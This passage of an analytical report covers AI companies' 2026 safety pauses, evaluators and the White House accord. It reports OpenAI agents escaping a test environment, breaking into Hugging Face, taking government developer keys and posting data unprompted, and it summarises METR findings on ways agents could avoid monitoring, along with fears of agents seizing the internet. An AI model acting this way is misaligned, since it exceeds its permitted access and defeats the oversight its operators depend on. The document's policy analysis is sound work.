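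OpenAI announced this pause about five days after the escape. Condon reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys to the Department of Education's data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI and both agencies said no non-public information seemed to have leaked.

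The escape explains the pause better than the bad publicity does, although the announcement's timing suggests a response to the publicity. The government cases were months old, and OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the events of 20 September. It isn't clear why the announcement took five days. OpenAI may have stopped the escaped model at once and then needed time to decide about the others. If the wider pause began only with the announcement, it lasted less than a week.

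OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. It did not name a test result or outside approval that would end the pause, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it restarted too early.

OpenAI's commercial work continued. On 29 September, while training was still paused, chief executive Sam Altman promoted scientific research from the company's labs at its developer conference in San Francisco. Six days after training resumed, OpenAI published the safety card for its update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

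### What METR found

On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, had spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to watch its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began.

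METR's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August description of its earlier monitoring as "especially focused" on internal use and on reinforcement learning runs for frontier models. OpenAI did admit that the monitoring hadn't covered every run with tools. The two accounts may refer to different systems or dates, but METR's suggests a much larger gap in coverage.

METR's findings also support the two employees who had complained about monitoring. OpenAI introduced much wider monitoring within weeks of the break-in, so it could probably have done so when they first asked. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), the company says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The escape in September suggests that monitoring isn't enough without a reliable way to shut a model down.

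### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI describes its August actions as pacing. Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to Forkast.

The Preparedness Framework seems to have influenced how OpenAI handled Astra. The company reported a worrying result within about a day, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and limited access to its most dangerous abilities, all before anyone was known to have misused the model. A company that wanted to get around its own policy could easily have asked for more evidence before saying anything. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking skills.

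But the framework doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped work in July, because OpenAI did not yet have Astra's results. The break-in also caused far less than the severe harm the framework is meant to prevent, and OpenAI later wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. The employees' warnings didn't lead to a pause either, although fixing the problem then might have prevented the accident. Roon, a commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote "Next time let's do it proactively" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

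Legal exposure probably added to the pressure. LASST sued too late to have caused either pause, but the risk of a lawsuit was foreseeable in July. If OpenAI had carried on as before and its agents had broken into a second company, it would have struggled to convince a court that it hadn't known the danger. The threat of federal action was probably weaker. Members of Congress were pressing for a slowdown, but President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

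The third explanation, that OpenAI was short of computing power and a pause was convenient, doesn't fit the timing of the August pause. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, just before it launched Astra and ran out of capacity. If it had been using safety as an excuse to save computing power, it would have kept that run on hold. The new monitoring also uses more computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was so popular. The explanation fits the September pause slightly better, since that pause came after the shortage, but a stop of less than a week would have saved relatively little.

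Others suspected financial trouble. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suggested that the pause was a cover for disappointing investors, but offered no evidence. OpenAI later postponed its share sale, but that doesn't show that it stopped training in the summer for financial reasons.

On this evidence, the accidents best explain why OpenAI stopped when it did, and Astra's test results help to explain why some work stayed on hold after the first two weeks. OpenAI's concern may still have been sincere, since people often take a danger seriously only after they have seen it. The evidence also suggests that OpenAI's framework was better at slowing the release of a model with alarming test scores than at making the company fix dangerous working practices.

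### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says pausing had "a real competitive cost", and in August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, and the public evidence suggests the setback was moderate.

The two weeks without reinforcement learning and the September stop add up to about 20 days, or 5% to 6% of a year. The largest run was delayed longer, but OpenAI's announcements don't give the date it would otherwise have started. In the meantime, the company could use at least some of that run's chips for smaller experiments or for customers.

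The delay to Astra's release can't have been very long, since OpenAI launched the model within five weeks of its 7 August warning and would have spent some of that time preparing the launch anyway. It then had more customers than it could serve, so launching a few weeks late probably didn't lose it much revenue. It may have lost some customers to Anthropic, which said in August that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That advantage can't have lasted long, since Anthropic had also announced a training pause by 2 September.

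Monitoring could cost more than the pauses because it continues after training resumes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI estimates monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, and that the company says it won't charge customers for it. If running those models took $500 million of computing, monitoring would add about $100 million.

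A rival that skipped the monitoring could run its models a fifth more for the same money. OpenAI will therefore have a reason to cut back on monitoring as long as its competitors do less of it.

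## The call to slow down in September 2026 and what followed

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so OpenAI's pauses raised the question of whether the industry could slow down together. On Saturday 12 September 2026, between the two pauses, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours.

Many of their employees had already asked for something similar. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking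 Machines, also wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

By September, less than two months before the midterm elections, politicians were interested too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session so they could act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

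### Amodei's plan

The day began with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

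His other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he wanted every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

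Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

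Amodei wanted outsiders to confirm that companies had taken enough time to align and safeguard their models, but he did not propose to stop training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

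International agreements could also start small. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of agreement in Amodei's plan. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a harder one still would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with a deterrent.

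### Who promised what

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

These endorsements sounded alike, but they committed the companies to very different things. The table includes what Altman said over the next few days.

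| Leader | What he committed his company to | What he only favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Giving outside evaluators employee-like access, starting at once | Common standards, limits on the rate of progress, international agreements |
| Altman, OpenAI | Following Anthropic on evaluators | Pacing in general, and a federal framework of safety standards |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Nothing specific | Amodei's argument |
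| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | The direction of Amodei's plan |

Even Anthropic's commitment would not slow anything by itself. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but Anthropic had not yet made that promise. It already had a reason to want evaluators, since most of its safety framework relied on its own judgement. Its commitment still went well beyond what the other companies offered, because it took effect immediately and didn't depend on what others did.

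### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators get an office, a badge and a company laptop. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished products. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Unlike bank supervisors, who have the power of the state behind them, evaluators had no authority under the September plan to stop a training run or a launch.

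Within about a month, Anthropic had begun giving this access to a team from METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said that evaluators needed expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

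METR sent six people to Anthropic. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic being able to veto them. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

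The new terms were better than the old ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR wrote their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed the review. Anthropic did not veto it or remove anything from it. But a company that can veto a review has some influence over it even if it never uses that power, because the reviewers know that a harsh verdict might not be published.

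On 5 November, METR published a much deeper investigation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. In August the company had told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators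 implied a speed-up of 1.97. If that figure is right, the public statement was accurate but not very informative, especially since a doubling of the speed of AI progress is one of the triggers in Anthropic's safety framework.

So METR told the public something that Anthropic had left out, as an evaluator should. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern for a company that is trying to slow a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence they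 are missing.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives good reasons for evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring the danger, so evaluators can't just follow a standard checklist. If they published their evidence, other companies could copy what works, scientists outside the industry could contribute, and the public could tell tough evaluators from lenient ones. If most of the evidence is secret, readers have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

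OpenAI had made less visible progress by December. METR's three-week inspection of OpenAI's internal monitoring was useful, but it wasn't the ongoing presence that Altman had said the company would accept. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a permanent team like the one at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic went further by moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, which Amodei disclosed in a second essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

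If that account is right, the delay differs from OpenAI's pauses, which followed accidents. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. But pretraining is only one stage of development. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers could keep looking for better training methods and the company could use the chips for other work, so the finished model might be delayed by less than six weeks.

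As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. The company can keep working during the wait, but only with the help of its older models.

The effect of the wait therefore depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster than the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose seven days. The rule slows a company most when its models are improving fastest, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

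The third measure was a restricted internal rollout, which embedded evaluators could check more easily than other outsiders can. This restriction matters more for Amodei's first worry than delaying the public launch would. A company that withholds a model from customers but lets all its researchers use it can still speed up its own research, and may have more computing power to do so.

In the second essay, Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards complying with a law he would like to see. It would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, and let the government block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends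 for the law. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, so the shorter wait isn't necessarily hypocritical, but it shows how much of the slowdown he thinks only a government can deliver.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposals the same day in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), signed by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the company itself. Amodei's essays are mostly about how fast AI progresses, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how far it gets ahead of people. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

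They proposed two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each new capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI wants the first safety check to be about how well people can monitor a model, but it did not say where the threshold should be or what a company would have to show.

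To measure progress, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If a model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is

(1/*p*<sub>1</sub> × 1/*p*<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/*p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>

For example, if a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over those two words is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. This is the same perplexity as choosing each word from four equally likely options. OpenAI said it would publish how its own scores had changed over time.

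This disclosure is useful because perplexity is harder to present misleadingly than a list of favourable benchmark results. But scores are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text. Perplexity also mainly reflects pretraining, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss such an improvement.

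*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what OpenAI had promised by 30 November, since it had proposed no number and an evolving limit can always be raised. Still, proposing a common measure is a necessary start, because nobody can enforce a shared limit that companies measure in different ways. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not accompany its proposals with a new delay, though it pointed out that it had already paused training and that this had put it at some competitive disadvantage.

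### What slowed down

If the industry was slowing down that autumn, its customers would hardly have noticed. The table lists the main releases by both companies.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
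| 7 October | OpenAI | Updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| By 23 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| By the end of November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The last two dates are approximate. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (November 2026) describes a computer science paper from 23 November that credits its main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's two models that month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

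Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which is very good at hacking, ten days after Amodei published his essay. The release didn't break a promise, since Amodei had not offered to delay releases. Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on the model before the essay came out. The first clear change to releases came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2, so the pause will have little effect on the company unless it lasts for some time.

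Cotra notes that both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning before the essay, because of the summer's incidents. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in late September, and Anthropic then postponed its pretraining run. So the safeguards of 2026 delayed some training but had hardly any visible effect on releases until the end of November.

Even the slowdown in training may be smaller than the speedup AI brings to research. Suppose a company's research now runs at twice its former speed, and it loses 20 days of a 91-day quarter to pauses. In the remaining 71 days it makes as much progress as it used to make in 142, so over the quarter it still progresses more than 50% faster than before. The company moves more slowly than it would without pauses, but the public would still see AI speeding up. Amodei had more or less predicted this in September, when he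 wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

### Sacks's dare and the money at stake

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, responded to the essay late that Saturday. Berkowitz reports that Sacks in effect dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, it would show that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

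It was a good challenge, because a company that gives something up is more believable than one that only asks for rules. But failing it would not have proved what Sacks said it would, because managers who sincerely want everyone to slow down may still refuse to do it alone, for the same reason that both companies release early in the two-company game. In practice, both companies did slow down a little without a law. Anthropic's pretraining delay in particular met the challenge, though six weeks is a small sacrifice.

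The charge of regulatory capture also fits badly with some of what Amodei asked for. A company that wanted rules to protect its position would usually seek a single weak federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. In his second essay, Amodei instead wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and said that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on liability and the states. A waiting period would also restrict whichever company had the most capable model, and in November 2026 that could easily have been Anthropic.

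Experts and former government evaluators made a subtler version of the charge that is harder to dismiss. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), they told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. Her point is fair about the general debate, but it applies less well to Amodei's essay, since one of his two reasons was a real hacking incident.

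Another objection is that companies can't be trusted to police themselves, and the summer's escapes are good evidence for it. In their replies to the Associated Press, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI mentioned its training pause. Neither reply answers the objection, because a company can support regulation and still supervise itself badly until a law takes effect. Embedded evaluators are a better answer, though so far Anthropic chooses who they are and what they must leave out.

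Both companies had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delays. The Associated Press noted that the companies had been presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. If investors want a careful company, announcing safeguards is good for business, and Anthropic's share price rose when it paused its releases. That rise makes the delays weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice than a fall would have, though it doesn't prove that the company slowed down to please investors.

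Anthropic announced the pretraining delay after it had sold its shares, so the announcement could not have reduced what the company raised. The date on which it decided on the delay isn't public. If it decided before the sale, investors might reasonably ask why they weren't told. If it decided afterwards, it did so without the pressure of a pending sale.

By contrast, Altman said in an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That is plausible, since shareholders who can sell at any moment tend to dislike expensive delays. But a private company also doesn't have to publish a prospectus that lists its accidents, and OpenAI had just had several embarrassing ones. The postponement probably cost OpenAI more than its pauses did, in capital it could have raised,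 but there is too little evidence to say how much safety had to do with the decision.

Berkowitz suggests that the companies were really choosing between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". On that view, any company that expects to dominate an enormous market would lose little from a few weeks' delay, and a harder test of its willingness to slow down would be a delay long enough to put that position at risk.

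### Too weak for the danger

Some critics took the opposite view from Sacks, believing that the companies were sincere about the danger but that their measures were far too small for it. Mowshowitz called the standard Anthropic sets for other companies "woefully inadequate", and so thought the race to the top achieves too little for what it gives up.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how small these delays were. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has a model of how AI progress might accelerate as AI takes over research. In the model, if companies keep to the 14-day wait throughout the acceleration, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second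 by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

These are median results with wide uncertainty, from a model of something that has never happened. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers. In that ranking, a short wait for every new model has a larger effect than a longer delay to one training run, though the six-week delay got more news coverage.

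Simply adding the two estimates for Anthropic's measures gives a delay of about two and a half weeks. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the measures would provide about 5% of one year. He also feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Someone who believed that, and could gain only two and a half weeks alone, would have to rely on governments and rivals for almost all of the extra time.

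Anthropic's best reply is that these are experiments. Lifland agrees that the 14-day wait is "non-negligible" and a good way to practise a method that could later become much stricter. A company that has tried a two-week wait will know which kinds of research it affects and how staff might get around it, which would help anyone writing a law. But the reply is convincing only if the waits get longer, and Anthropic has not said when or under what conditions they would.

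Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about the goal. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. Pacing might be enough if researchers are a year or two from a reliable solution, but it would only postpone the problem if they are ten years away.

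### Competition with China

The most common argument against any slowdown is that China won't join in. Berkowitz reports that nobody in China seemed to be having similar second thoughts, and that Sacks and others spent that Saturday warning that adversaries would catch up. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China, according to the Associated Press.

Amodei largely accepts the premise. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and that slowing further would create a serious national security risk. For example, if American companies are nine months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead will be gone after 18 months. The Americans will have made nine months of progress in that time, which gives them nine extra months for safety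 work. They can't gain more without falling behind.

In this example the whole lead provides less time than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for. His plan therefore needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China, and he proposes to work on both. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that America has ways to hold China back besides racing it. Better security also helps, since a Chinese group that stole a model's weights would catch up at once, so Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until it could protect the weights might do more to preserve the American lead than to shrink it.

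Lifland starts from the same premise but concludes that, if safety needs many years and the lead is much shorter, an agreement with China should be the main goal, not just the last step of a plan. Lifland thinks an American pause would show China that the US was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies could resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The weakness of this proposal is that nobody knows how China's government would respond to a pause, and the US would lose part of its lead while finding out. Amodei's proposal has a weakness too, because he says little in his second essay about what to do if the lead runs out before the safety work is finished.

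### Agreements between rivals

If every American company slowed down, none would lose ground to a domestic rival, but antitrust law may prohibit them from agreeing to do so. The law restricts agreements between competitors because they usually harm customers. If three carmakers agreed to delay their new models for six months, buyers would have less choice and the companies could charge more for the old ones. An agreement between three AI developers to delay their new models would look much the same, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

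Altman seemed less worried. He said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The two men were probably talking about different things. A company can lawfully slow down, hire evaluators or publish its safety methods on its own, but it takes a much bigger legal risk if it slows down on condition that its competitors do too.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in mid-September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That would mean the talks began before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's representatives later told reporters that the companies had discussed pausing development, the Associated Press reported. Discussing a pause isn't the same as agreeing to one, but it might still raise antitrust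 concerns.

Companies can get some of the benefits of an agreement without making one. If Anthropic publicly adopts a 14-day wait and evaluators confirm that it complies, OpenAI can decide on its own to do the same. Cotra observes that privately sharing detailed information with competitors is socially and legally difficult, so companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish. This is another reason to regret the redactions in METR's assessment, since the people best placed to use the missing evidence work for Anthropic's rivals.

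However, matching each other in public works only while every company chooses to go along. Any of them could stop waiting when it had a promising model and a rival close behind, and the others could not make it keep its word. A government could require them all to wait, or give them legal permission to agree to wait, which is why both Amodei and Altman had asked the US government for rules.

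## The White House accord of September 2026

AI companies had asked the government for rules, and its first response was another voluntary pledge. On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, and six companies signed a two-page document, which he published on Truth Social. The document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The first name is misleading because "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. He signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the term too.

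*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. On the day of the signing, OpenAI was in its second training pause and faced a new lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to The Next Web, although both had signed the White House pledges of 2023. Neither company seems to have given a public reason. Microsoft probably doesn't object to outside scrutiny itself, since its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes well beyond the accord. The company may have thought the accord too weak, or it may have had reasons unrelated to safety.

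### Four layers of control

Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
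3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Banks organise risk management in much the same way, so that each group can catch what the others miss. Suppose a company has an alarm that should go off when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. The internal team might stage 50 fake escapes and count the alarms. The auditor would stage some of its own, and the board committee would hear about it if the alarm missed 20 of the fake escapes. If the internal team has a 60% chance of finding a serious gap and the auditor independently has a 50% chance, both will miss it only 20% of the time. But the auditor adds much less if it looks only where the internal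 team tells it to.

The accord is fairly well suited to the accidents of that summer. Mascellino notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. At OpenAI, two employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in, to no effect. An internal team that reports to independent directors could have taken the same warning to people who weren't responsible for the launch schedule. This reporting line may be the most useful part of the accord, although it will work better at some companies than others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace inconvenient directors.

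The accord also improves on the 2023 pledges, which left nobody in charge of checking whether companies kept them.

As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers requires a company to delay a release. They include no minimum testing period, no capability threshold and no test result that would stop a launch, and the auditor has no veto. Even a company with excellent controls could learn from them that its new model is dangerous, inform the board and release the model anyway.

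The duty to fix problems is the part of the accord most likely to slow a company down. A board committee that learned of a serious flaw a week before a launch might well insist on a repair first. But the accord sets no deadline for repairs, so the company could also launch on time and fix the flaw later without clearly violating the accord.

### The December deadlines

The September text contained no dates. The companies later agreed to dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each of the six companies has now promised.

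| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

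These dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and any that can't will have broken its promise. The board meeting is only an aim, so a company can fail to hold one without breaking a promise.

Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, get its first report in 2028, and still have met the hiring deadline. The order is also odd, because the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards it would presumably audit against. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

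The companies set those standards themselves, and the standards will largely determine how much the accord costs them. Companies of this size can easily afford a monitoring team and an auditor, but good technical controls may be expensive, judging by the computing power that OpenAI's new monitoring uses. A company could therefore limit its costs by writing a modest roadmap.

The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. The companies still have some reason to keep their promises, because this administration can hurt a company without a formal penalty, as it did when Anthropic lost its government business. But Anthropic was punished for being too restrictive, so the threat of the administration's displeasure does not reliably encourage caution.

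Existing law could also make some of the promises enforceable. If a company copies them into the safety framework that California requires, it could be fined for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

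### What the White House gained

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House's terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord suited Trump, who opposed both a slowdown and new legislation. After a summer of escaped AI agents, and with the midterm elections five weeks away, doing nothing would have looked bad, and the accord let him show that he had acted without slowing the companies down.

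Trump also gave a practical reason for leaving the job to the companies. He told reporters that the models are very hard for outsiders to examine because they are so complex, and he praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen. Few officials could inspect a frontier model without help, but the accord relies on outsiders who can, and METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic shows that some exist.

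In December, after the elections, the White House brought the companies back and made them agree to dates, which it had no need to do if it only wanted a photo opportunity. The administration may sincerely believe that companies will fix their security faster than Congress could write a law, which was not hard to argue in the autumn of 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI had advanced so much that it had "rendered obsolete" the proposals from an earlier House task force, and called consensus "elusive".

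### What the companies gained

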